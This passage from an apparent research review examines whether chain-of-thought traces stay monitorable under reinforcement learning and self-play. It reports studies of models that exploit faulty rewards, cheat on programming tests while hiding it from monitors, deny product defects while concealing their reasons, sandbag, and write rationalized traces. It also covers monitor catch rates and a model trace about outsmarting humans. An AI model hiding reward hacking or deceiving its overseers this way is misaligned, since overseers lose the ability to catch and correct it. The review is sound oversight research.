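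Rising monitorability is compatible with the falls in causal importance that Yu and colleagues found on many tasks, because the two measures describe different properties. For example, the trace "The professor says 155, so I'll go with that" is highly monitorable because it shows why the model answered 155. But the answer doesn't causally depend on the trace, because if a researcher deletes it, the model can still read the professor's opinion in the prompt and give the same answer.

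A trace can also be useful to a monitor without being complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that already knows this can still follow the calculation.

### Larger training runs

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Some of the paper's 13 evaluations used planted hints, while others tested whether a monitor could identify the steps a model took to solve a problem or predict from the trace whether the model would cheat. Monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could still reduce monitorability. The results don't show how often training reused each problem.

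One test, for *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly), did seem to show a late drop, which Guan and colleagues traced to a flaw in the scoring. They had kept every problem where the model gave the target answer more often with a prompt encouraging sandbagging than without it. By late in the run, that prompt had almost no effect on the model's answers, and many of those differences were due to chance. The monitor therefore appeared to miss sandbagging on problems where the model had not sandbagged.

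The corrected method uses 60% of the attempts at each problem to decide whether the prompt had a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of problems qualified, too few to report a score. The corrected results therefore no longer show the apparent decline, but they also provide no evidence about how monitorable sandbagging would have been at that stage.

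Xiong and colleagues' results may have the same weakness, since they took only four attempts at each multiple-choice question with a given hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a quarter of the time whether or not it sees the hint. With four attempts with the hint and four without, the hint would appear to work on about a third of problems by chance. If training made the models less susceptible to hints, these chance cases would lower their scores late in training, which could explain some of the decline after mathematics training.

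Newer evidence from OpenAI is less reassuring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a model better able to control what it writes in its trace. According to the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI's Astra model is less monitorable than earlier ones.

### When the reward causes the behaviour

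When a model recalls an answer it learned in training, its prompt contains no hint that the model could mention. None of these studies tests whether a monitor can detect such recall. Yan and Hewitt (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, where they taught models bad behaviour through the reward alone.

They used three tasks. In one, the prompt set a word limit but the reward went to responses that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two responses that people liked equally, and the reward favoured the one written by Google's Gemini over the one by Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the prompt asked for a correct program, but the reward went to programs that passed only some of the tests. They also trained a control copy of each model with a reward that matched the prompt.

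The models learned the rewarded behaviour, but usually kept writing about the stated task. On the word-limit task, they planned to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the bad responses. These are averages over three models, before and after a remedy that the researchers also tested:

| Task | Bad responses, ordinary training | g-mean², ordinary training | Bad responses, with remedy | g-mean², with remedy |
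|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 0.21 | 78% | 0.47 |
| Scoring responses | 98% | 0.02 | 100% | 0.38 |
| Programming | 62% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.25 |

"Degrades" in the paper's title is a little strong. The models rarely misbehaved before this training, so there is no earlier score for detecting that misbehaviour. The experiment does show that a model can learn to exploit a faulty reward without revealing this in its trace, even though nobody trained it to hide anything.

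The rewards were also unusual in that they directly opposed the instructions. But when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. The best-scoring model in that version, gpt-oss-120b, often listed the many topics it planned to cover, which let the monitor guess that the response would be long.

These results fit the evidence about attention to the prompt. Hint tests put the cause of the behaviour in the prompt, so a model may mention it simply because it is discussing the prompt. In these experiments, both copies of a model saw the same prompt and only the reward differed. A high score on hint tests may therefore be weak evidence that a trace would reveal memorization or a shortcut learned in training.

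The remedy trains the model to state the cause in words again. After a first training run, another language model reads responses that earned different rewards and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers keep the description that most raises an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then train the original model again, adding the description to the prompt for half of its attempts. They compute the update as if the description had not been in those prompts, so the model learns to mention the reward without being told about it.

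After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of the bad responses, and one model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution" in its trace. The training mostly exposed bad behaviour rather than preventing it, as the models still misbehaved in 79% of their responses, compared with 87% before. It also led the monitor to flag more traces from correctly trained models, especially on the scoring task.

### Training models to reveal influences

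Fu and colleagues trained models to reveal influences that come from the prompt. They wrote pairs of prompts, one with and one without an added influence, such as a suggested answer, a relevant medical finding or an incentive to lie. In one method, they told a copy of the model to explain how the influence affected its decision, then trained the original to imitate the copy's traces without being given that instruction. In another, a copy given the same instruction scored the original model's own traces word by word.

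The third method was reinforcement learning with this reward:

| | Trace credits the influence | Trace doesn't credit it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the influence | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't follow it | −2 | 0 |

They applied each method to three models and had three monitors score the results. Monitorability improved in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor on the usual score, and in 26 on the stricter score, which is based on the lowest possible detection rate. Reinforcement learning on Mistral Small 3.2 produced the largest gain, raising the usual score from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100 and the stricter score from 36.6 to 61.6.

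One prompt was a question about how to market an app that collects user data, and it included a warning that downloads might suffer without a focus on privacy. The original model wrote that it must refuse to put downloads ahead of honesty, then advertised the app's privacy anyway. The trained versions gave equally misleading answers, but their traces linked those answers to the pressure for downloads. All three monitors flagged every trace they judged from the trained versions, but had missed nearly all of those from the original model.

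The reward could teach a model to go along with requests to deceive, because openly giving in to pressure gets a higher reward than ignoring it. The model also gets the full reward for citing an influence that made no difference to its answer, because the reward doesn't check what the model would have answered without that influence. Fu and colleagues didn't test whether the gains persist when a prompt tells the model to hide its reasons.

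### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues used a reward that doesn't require knowing which influence or misbehaviour to look for. It compares how well a model's output follows from its own trace with how well the same output follows from the other traces in its group:

reward = [log(probability after its own trace) − log(average probability after all traces in the group)] / length of output

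Suppose a group has four traces. The answer 145 has probability 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others, so the average is 0.3. The reward for this one-token answer is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the answer has probability 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is 0. A short answer to a well-practised problem may therefore provide almost no signal, because every trace leads to it, though longer outputs can still differ.

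The method ignores differences among the most informative quarter of traces, so that training concentrates on the rest. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from developing a private code.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor:

| Model | Programs that cheated | Correct programs | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
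|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New reward without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New reward with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, the share of programs that cheated undetected fell from about 85% to 17%. Most of the drop came from less cheating, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. The model had shifted towards traces that already led it to write correct code.

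In another experiment, a customer-support model had learned from invented documents to deny product defects and conceal its reasons. The new training reduced its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases with a defect. The monitor caught 39.5% of the denials before this training and 93.1% afterward.

The researchers also tried to repair traces that had become less informative after training for brevity. A judge scored gpt-oss-120b's traces on how complete and readable they were. On a set of expert-level science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the loss in that score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

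They then checked whether the answers depended more on these repaired traces. The share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose only from 37.4% to 41.9%, which could be due to chance. The traces had become noticeably more informative to a reader, but there was little sign that the model relied on them more.

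## What changes when the model writes its own problems

A long training run on a fixed set of problems has to repeat them. In self-play, the model keeps writing new problems, so it has less to memorize, but it may write problems with no definite answer or keep rewriting old ones.

### The Absolute Zero loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to write short Python tasks and to solve them. The only example they supplied was a trivial program that returns its own input. Each task has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to find one of them. An invented program for the earlier problem about free seats would be:

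```
def free_seats(rows, seats, people):
    return rows * seats - people
```

With the input (14, 12, 23), it returns 145. The model can practise on it in three ways:

| Kind of task | What the solver sees | What it must find | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and (14, 12, 23) | The output | The answer must equal 145 |
| Abduction | The program and 145 | An input | The program must return 145 for that input |
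| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a description | The program | The new program must also work on hidden inputs |

In the abduction task, a single row of 145 empty seats would also pass. In the induction task, a program that only lists the outputs the solver has seen fails on the hidden inputs, much as the lists of trains failed after renaming.

One round of training works like this:

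1. **Propose.** The model sees several earlier tasks, along with an instruction to write a different one, and writes a program and an input. For an induction task, it gets an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. **Run.** Python runs the program, and the output becomes the stored answer.
3. **Admit.** The training code rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use forbidden packages or give a different output on a second run.
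4. **Solve.** The model attempts the tasks, and Python checks its answers.
5. **Reward.** The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeds.
6. **Update.** Training adjusts the one model using the results of both roles.

Running a program twice is a weak test of whether it always gives the same output, because a program that picks one of two outputs at random passes half the time.

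If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, then

proposer reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

This formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver ever solves, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one solved four times gets 0.5. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. It lowered final accuracy by 2%, so the exact shape of the reward may not matter much.

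The solver loses half a point for a wrong answer and a full point for a badly formatted one. As in ordinary RLVR, the reward does not measure whether the reasoning is sound.

Training can also reuse old tasks. Every valid task joins a pool, even if it was too easy to earn the proposer any reward. When the proposer writes too few valid tasks to fill a batch, the training code draws the rest from this pool.

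### Self-play against human-written problems

Absolute Zero matched or beat models trained on thousands of human-written problems, at least on a combined score. These are average accuracies for versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Human-written problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, from the coding model | 0 | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
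| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3% | 33.5% | 47.4% |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2% | 45.8% | 41.5% |

The mathematics result is more surprising because the model practised only on code. Its mathematics average was 23.9% before training. Three of the four models trained on human-written mathematics still did better at mathematics, though the models in the table started from different versions of Qwen.

Self-play raised Llama3.1-8B's combined average from 16.0% to 19.2%, while SimpleRL, which trains on a fixed bank of mathematics problems, raised it from the same starting point to 20.5%. On this evidence, self-play is roughly as good for accuracy as a fixed bank.

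Learning to write better problems accounts for little of the gain. Zhao and colleagues started with the ordinary 7B model, which had a combined average of 39.8%. When they trained it only as a solver and prompted it to propose tasks, the average rose to 45.4%. Training both roles raised it to 46.8%, so four-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on training the proposer. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports a similar result with the coding model. Training only the solver gave 48.0% on a set of mathematics tests in a single run, and adding Absolute Zero's proposer reward gave an average of 47.7% over three runs.

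### New versions of bank problems

Another approach keeps the human-written bank and has the model write variations on its problems. In *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model first attempts problems from the bank. When it solves a problem only occasionally, the training program gives it one of its correct solutions and prompts it to write a new problem with the same answer. The model then attempts the new problem, and the verifier checks its response against the original problem's answer.

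For example, the model might use the solution "14 × 12 = 168, 168 − 23 = 145" to write a problem about how many eggs are left after 23 break in a box of 14 trays with 12 eggs each. The answer should still be 145, so nobody has to work out a new one.

At first, the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver got the expected answer at least once. The model exploited this by filling its problems with hints or even the answer. Liang and colleagues therefore rewarded only problems that the solver got right some of the time, within set limits. This discourages giveaways, but it doesn't prove that the stored answer to a new problem is correct, because the solver could get the expected answer to a faulty problem by making a mistake.

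They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a bank of about 17,000 problems and tested it on six sets of difficult mathematics. To find out whether the gain came simply from more practice, they also ran two controls:

| Training | Correct on one attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 22.5% | 44.6% |
| Ordinary RLVR, continued to match the amount of practice | 24.6% | 46.3% |
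| Ordinary RLVR, with extra attempts at hard problems | 21.7% | 50.9% |
| RLVR with new versions of hard problems | 27.9% | 53.1% |

The new versions did best on both measures. But extra attempts at the same hard problems produced about three-quarters of the gain over 32 attempts, which means much of that gain came from working on hard problems rather than rewriting them. The advantage on a single attempt seems to depend on the new versions.

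The largest gains were on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 52.5% to 70.8% on the 2024 exam and from 42.4% to 65.2% on the 2025 exam. The researchers used scores on these two exams to choose which checkpoints to report, which may inflate those results. On two sets of olympiad problems, the same measure fell slightly.

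Rewriting also made one kind of overfitting worse. Every answer in this bank is a whole number, and the rewritten problems keep the same answers. On MATH500, which also includes other kinds of answers, the model scored 75.6%, compared with 87.0% after ordinary RLVR. Adding 8,000 problems with more varied answers raised the score to 88.6%.

Because the answer stays the same, this method is no better than paraphrasing at ruling out memorization. Problems with new numbers and answers would be better at ruling it out, but someone or something would have to work out those answers.

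### Whether solutions stay varied

Liang and colleagues blame much of the loss of variety in RLVR on training with too few problems. In an early experiment, the entropy of the model's wording fell more slowly when they added 36,000 rephrased problems to a bank of 12,000, and it began to rise again when they replaced the rephrased problems at step 300. In the main experiments, entropy stayed fairly stable with new versions of problems but kept falling with the fixed bank.

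New problems don't always prevent entropy collapse. Chae and colleagues found that entropy collapsed in Absolute Zero models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, even though the tasks kept changing. It fell more slowly when they stopped training the model to propose tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that traces also grow more alike on problems the model hasn't practised.

They also measured how often the models solved a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. Models trained with self-play did better than untrained models when given few attempts, but slightly worse when given many, though the second difference was small enough to be chance. Self-play had therefore mostly made good answers easier to sample, without clearly enabling the models to solve new problems.

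Chae and colleagues say that self-play reduces performance at many attempts less than RLVR does, and suggest that the changing problems preserve more variety. Their curves compare self-play only with the untrained models, so the contrast with RLVR appears to rest on earlier studies. Training copies of the same model with each method would give better evidence.

They also argue that self-play can't produce solutions outside the original model's range, because it is still RLVR with a different source of problems. Liang and colleagues, however, found that a 32B model trained with self-play stayed ahead of the original on MATH500 even with 1,024 attempts per problem, while one trained with ordinary RLVR fell behind. On the invitational exams, both kinds of training stayed ahead. The two papers use different models, tasks and sources of problems, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A test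 with 1,024 attempts would also almost certainly miss a solution that the original model finds once in a million attempts, even though that solution is in principle within its range.

### What happens without a filter

Training in the Absolute Zero loop can fail completely without the filter that admits problems to the pool. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict their output. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice, but when the filter was off, any proposal that the training code could parse entered the pool.

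They also compared two rewards for the solver. One checked its answer against Python's output, and the other measured how many of its 16 attempts agreed. As a control, they repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operations, in which every accepted program has exactly one whole-number output. In these runs, the proposer's reward used the true output:

| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
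|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Correct output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Off | Correct output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |

When the reward depended on the correct output, training without the filter failed only in Python. Pu and colleagues explain that the proposer wrote programs whose output depends on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python lists a set's members. The solver can't predict such output, so checking against it teaches nothing useful. The tiny language has no such programs, and the model stayed close to its starting accuracy there.

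This explains why the Python model stopped learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero. It must have learned something harmful from the unfiltered tasks, which also included programs that crash.

The proposer's reward may have worsened the collapse. Pu and colleagues set it to one minus the solver's success rate, so an impossible task earns the full reward. Absolute Zero gives no reward for tasks that the solver never solves, so without its filter it might do less badly than this collapse suggests.

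In another set of runs, with agreement as the reward, the filter let through a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. Accuracy on Python outputs fell only slightly, from 0.674 to 0.668 at 5% and 0.651 at 20%, but collapsed to 0.004 at 40%. At 40%, the average over a broader set of tests was still 0.329, slightly above the untrained model's 0.313, so someone watching only that average could have missed the collapse.

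Another run started with a strict filter, then let through 5% after step 150. By step 500, its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict filter throughout. This is odd because the run that let through 5% from the beginning was almost unharmed. Either late contamination does more damage or results vary a lot between runs.

### When agreement replaces correctness

Rewarding agreement among the solver's attempts is appealing in self-play because it needs no answer key. If 12 of 16 attempts give the same answer, each of those 12 receives a reward of 12/16, or 0.75, and an attempt that agrees with no other receives 1/16.

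Without the filter, attempts by Pu and colleagues' model agreed almost perfectly within about 200 steps but were almost never correct. Once all 16 attempts agree, no training signal is left to correct the mistake. The same thing happened to a lesser degree in the tiny language, so ambiguous programs can't be the whole cause.

Surprisingly, the collapse came faster when the proposer's reward used Python's true output than when it used the proposer's own guess. Pu and colleagues suggest that the proposer rewarded using the true output wrote cleaner tasks, on which the solver could more easily reach agreement. Both runs ended near zero, and a difference in speed between two runs is fairly weak evidence for this explanation.

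Rahman and colleagues give a striking example of what such a reward can do to a trace. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems and rewarded answers that matched the majority of 16 attempts. Accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model responded to two of the problems like this:

| Problem | Result in the trace | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
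| How much sugar to dissolve in 100 g of water for a given concentration | 0.2 moles × 342 g per mole = 68.4 g | 0 | 1 |
| The top speed of a wheel driven by torque τ₀ and slowed by friction kω | τ₀/k | 0 | 1 |

In both cases the trace reaches the correct result, but the model then answers 0. Because every attempt answers 0, that is the majority answer, and the verifier gives it the full reward.

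Here the reasoning is good but the answer is wrong, whereas most of the mismatches described so far involved correct answers with poor reasoning. Someone who read only the trace would expect the model to answer correctly. The final answer clearly didn't depend on the result the model had just written down.

When the reward is based on agreement, a model can earn it on every problem by always giving the same answer. This behavior probably began on problems where 0 was already the most common answer, then spread to others. Nothing in the reward pushed the model to stop writing out its working.

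This run used a fixed set of problems rather than self-play, so the collapse came from the reward and not from the source of the problems. If the run used the same 1,024 problems as the paper's main comparison, with 64 per step, each had come up about 53 times by step 846. That much repetition may have helped the model settle on 0, but the paper reports no such collapse when the reward used stored answers.

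The example also counts against Pu and colleagues' broader conclusion that a strict filter keeps training stable whatever the reward. Training collapsed even on a curated set of science problems, which had in effect already been filtered. Pu and colleagues' filtered runs lasted at most 700 steps and covered only one kind of task, predicting a program's output, where the majority answer may usually be right. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting brought lasting gains only for a model that specialized in mathematics.

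### Old problems in new wording

Even with a strict filter, a proposer can run out of useful problems. In Pu and colleagues' best run, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks kept arriving. It then improved more slowly until step 440, mostly by repeating old tasks, before it stopped improving. Late in a strictly filtered run, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to difficulty, since few proposals still suited the solver's level. By then the model was training on a nearly fixed bank of problems that it had written itself.

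Proposed problems that are accepted may be less new than they look. A problem about 10 chickens and rabbits with 28 legs has the same solution as one about 10 bicycles and cars with 28 wheels, because both require solving x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28. A penalty for repeated wording would treat them as different problems, although the solver learns almost nothing new from the second.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of repetition in R-Zero, a self-play method that penalizes similar wording within a batch. GPT-4o checked each new question against the three most similar earlier ones for equivalent meaning. The share judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84% during training. The penalty for repeated wording fell over the same period, which on its own would suggest that the questions were becoming more varied.

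Some increase is expected because a longer history contains more questions to match. But when Li and colleagues trained a proposer to avoid its own earlier questions, the share fell from 59% to 53%, even though its history was also growing. To compare questions by method instead of wording, they had another model turn each one into a short program and measured how similar the programs were, so the questions about chickens and bicycles would look nearly identical.

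The less repetitive method also kept improving for longer. These are average scores on seven mathematics tests, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base:

| | Untrained | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |

R-Zero lost nearly all its gains in two rounds, while R-Diverse had not declined after five. Both methods took their answers from majority votes, so faulty answers alone can't explain the difference. Five rounds are only 75 training steps for the solver, though, so R-Diverse could still decline later. More than half of its questions still counted as repeats.

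Some deliberate repetition was useful. In R-Diverse, old questions made up 30% of the solver's training questions, and leaving them out lowered the final average by 1.4 points. This agrees with the earlier finding that reviewing mastered problems protects against forgetting. But when a proposer keeps supplying old problems as new ones, the training program can't control how much repetition there is.

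*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) makes the same criticism of penalties based on wording. Mishra's method sorts about 12,500 human-written problems into 128 groups by meaning and rewards the proposer more for questions in groups it has covered less. It beat five other self-play methods on six of seven mathematics tests. The method still needs human-written problems to define the groups.

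The proposer's reward can also directly encourage copying. *CompassPlay* rewards a proposer for tasks that would change the solver in the same direction as a reference task. In one experiment with mathematical theorems, the proposer could see the reference theorem, and the easiest way to match its effect was to copy it. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies, many with only the names changed. With a reward for difficulty alone, the share was below 1% by round 40. Each reward was tested in only one run, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying, although this measure too was based on shared words.

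Model-written problems may lack variety even before self-play begins, because strong models write a fairly narrow range of requests without human examples. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 general requests each, without examples, and estimated how many distinct kinds these contained. The estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4, 11.1 for GPT-5.5, and lower for two other models. Using a whole human-written dataset as examples raised it to 29.1.

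### What self-play does to the traces

Most of this research measures accuracy and variety, and covers the reasoning itself in much less detail. Zhao and colleagues describe how traces differed between tasks. When predicting a program's output, the model stepped through the program and wrote down intermediate values. When looking for an input that would produce a given output, it tried one, worked out the result, and tried another if the result didn't match. In one example, it tried [1, 2] and several other lists before finding that [2, −1, 1] made the program return 1.

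Traces became longer during training, most of all on tasks that required this kind of search. Chae and colleagues found that the proposer's questions became harder over time and that the trained solver wrote longer responses to the harder ones. The original model's response length varied much less with difficulty. The solver may have needed the extra text to work out hard answers, but length alone doesn't show that the answers depended on the trace.

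Absolute Zero also produced some disturbing text. In one trace, the Llama3.1-8B version wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment", report several instances of worrying reasoning from the model, and conclude that self-play still needs human oversight.

Such a sentence is hard to interpret. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails more often, so if the model wrote it while inventing a task, it may have been describing a difficult puzzle rather than a plan. Zhao and colleagues also don't report how often the original Llama model, or one trained on a fixed bank, writes similar things. The example still shows that training on correct answers alone doesn't prevent alarming text.

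None of these studies compares self-play with a fixed problem bank on causal reliance or monitorability. Self-play might do better because it gives the model fewer chances to memorize particular answers, and because a proposer that keeps raising the difficulty may force the solver to write out its intermediate results. But the experiments with REASONING GYM showed that answers can stop depending on traces when a model practises one kind of task for long enough, even though the individual problems were probably new. A proposer that keeps returning to the same few skills could have the same effect.

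Researchers could use Absolute Zero's deduction tasks to compare two copies of a model trained for the same number of attempts, one on a fixed bank of programs and one on programs it writes itself. The tasks suit this comparison because running a program and printing its variables gives the correct value at every step, so researchers could check each line of a trace without a human or another model. They could then change a value in the middle of a trace, as with the 168 seats, and see which copy's answer changes with it.

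## What follows for overseeing models by reading their reasoning

AI developers already use monitors that read traces for signs of misbehaviour, so it matters whether heavy repetition makes traces less trustworthy. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Repeating problems can let a model reach an answer without its trace.
2. The trace may then be a rationalization, which the model writes to fit an answer it already has.
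3. A rationalization gives a monitor less information about why the model acted as it did.
4. The habit carries over from practised problems to the tasks that overseers care about.

The first premise is sound in principle. RLVR can store an answer that the model already produces occasionally, and training on the same problem hundreds of times gives it many chances to do so. But none of the studies so far shows a model solving a practised problem and then repeating the old answer when the numbers change, which would be the most direct demonstration. The best evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, whose model hardly used its trace on many kinds of task, but that model had probably practised new problems rather than repeated ones.

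A model that has the answer early may still use its trace to check the answer rather than rationalize it. For example, if it remembers that 145 seats are free, it may multiply 14 by 12 and subtract 23, as a person might. It may also write almost nothing, as Llama did when its whole trace became placeholder text, which a monitor can easily notice. We don't know how often each of these happens on heavily practised problems.

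### What the monitor is looking for

How much a rationalization misleads a monitor depends on the question. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, follow earlier work in separating questions about influence, process and outcome. Here is how they apply to the problem about free seats:

| The monitor's question | Example | If the model recalled the answer |
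|---|---|---|
| Influence: why did the model respond this way? | Did it answer 145 because it had practised the problem? | The calculation in the trace suggests the wrong cause |
| Process: what steps did it take? | Did it multiply rows by seats? | The step is in the trace, but the answer may not have come from it |
| Outcome: what is the response like? | Will the final answer be 145? | The trace still predicts the answer |

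When a model recalls an answer, its trace becomes less reliable mainly as evidence of what influenced that answer. The trace usually still predicts the answer well, because the model writes it to fit. A monitor that checks whether a program cheats may therefore work well enough even if the trace is a rationalization. A monitor that looks for sandbagging needs the model's actual reasons, because the wrong answers are harmless in themselves and the worry is why the model gave them.

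A bad reward can also defeat outcome monitoring. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the monitor flagged only 18% of the bad responses. At that rate, an unflagged trace is weak evidence that an action is safe. Suppose 1% of a model's actions are harmful and the monitor raises no false alarms. If it catches 80% of the harmful actions, the chance that an unflagged action is harmful falls from 1% to 0.2%. If it catches 18%, the chance falls only to 0.8%.

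### Whether the habit carries over

The argument depends most on the claim that the habit carries over to new tasks, which is also the claim with the least direct evidence. Memorized answers are useless on new tasks, but the weakened connection between the trace and the answer might carry over. The model uses the same parameters for every task, so strengthening a direct route from question to answer on practised problems could strengthen similar routes elsewhere.

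Some side effects of practice do spread beyond the practised problems. Zhang, Yue and colleagues found that traces also grew more alike on unpractised problems, and Arunkumar and colleagues' model padded its explanations on new policies too. But neither result concerns rationalization, because a model can write repetitively or cite too many reasons while still depending on what it writes.

The evidence against carry-over is also indirect. After more than a million attempts at one problem, Wang and colleagues' model still wrote readable traces on test problems, but a readable trace can be a rationalization. Xiong and colleagues' models became easier to monitor early in training, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on OpenAI's two large training runs, reports no material decline in monitorability. But tests that plant hints in the prompt would probably miss a model's habit of hiding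 influences from its training.

How far the habit spreads also matters. It could spread to new problems of the same kind, to other problems with checkable answers, or to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent and uses tools. Overseers worry most about the agent tasks, but nearly all the evidence concerns the first two.

Agents might rationalize less, because an agent can't see a file's contents until it opens the file, so it can't have the whole solution in advance. It could still settle on an aim early, such as passing the tests by any means, and write its reasons afterwards. And if a developer trains an agent on programming tasks and then deploys it to write code, a habit of rationalizing would need to generalize very little to appear in deployment.

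An experiment could settle much of this by training three copies of a model for the same number of steps:

| Training problems | Visits to each | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 varied problems | 1 | Neither repetition nor a narrow range |
| 500 problems | 100 | Repetition and a narrow range |
| 500 templates, each with 100 sets of numbers | 1 | A narrow range without exact repetition |

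All three copies would then attempt the same unfamiliar agentic tasks, which would include opportunities to misbehave, and a monitor would read their traces. If the copy trained on 500 repeated problems was harder to monitor than the copy trained on 500 templates, the cause would be exact repetition. If those two were equally hard to monitor, the cause would be the narrow range of problems. Distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 60% would take about 390 cases of misbehaviour from each copy, which may be hard to collect from models that mostly behave well.

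Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use it to study rationalization if they can first identify rationalization reliably. Until someone runs such an experiment, it is reasonable to suspect that the habit of rationalizing spreads to similar problems, but any claim that it spreads to unfamiliar agentic work is a guess.

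### Tasks that force a model to write

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give the best reason to keep trusting traces on the tasks that matter in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They distinguish a model's propensity to reason in text, which training could remove, from its need to do so. They argue that a model can't finish a hard enough task without writing down its intermediate results.

The reason is the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens (words or parts of words), but it can't return to an earlier layer unless the model writes a token and then reads it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, so before it writes anything, it can carry out at most 28 steps, one per layer, each depending on the last. Every token it writes allows up to 28 more. Long chains of reasoning therefore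 have to pass through the trace.

Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human text in pretraining, so by default people can understand what the models write. They think the gravest risks, such as a model sabotaging work or copying itself elsewhere undetected, probably require long planning. A model can't have memorized a plan for a new situation, however often it trained on the same mathematics problems.

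But training changes which tasks are hard for a model. A model that has practised a task for long enough may no longer need a trace for it, and it could also stop needing one for a way of cheating that was frequently rewarded. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that a trace could contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They don't regard a clean trace as strong evidence of safety when the task doesn't require one.

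Bürger and colleagues tested whether monitoring works when the model does need its trace. They point out that a model may need the trace for one part of a task while the factor of interest enters in another way. They distinguish four levels, illustrated here by a model that makes a medical diagnosis and a monitor that wants to know whether the patient's age affected it:

| Level | What the model needs the trace for | How age could affect the diagnosis |
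|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model knows the diagnosis before it writes |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It converts laboratory values in writing, then takes age into account in a single step |
| 2 | Processing the factor | Age subtly shifts the written reasoning throughout |
| 3 | Reasoning about the factor at length | It has to devote many consecutive steps mainly to age |

An answer recalled from practice is at level 0, where earlier research found that monitors fail. The new experiments looked for failures at levels 1 and 2.

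In one of them, Qwen3-8B assigned patients to one of ten thyroid conditions using 22 attributes, such as laboratory values and medication history. Bürger and colleagues counted the trace as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without a trace. They then removed one attribute from the patient's description and sampled new traces. As with planted hints, the difference in success rates gives a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the attribute influenced.

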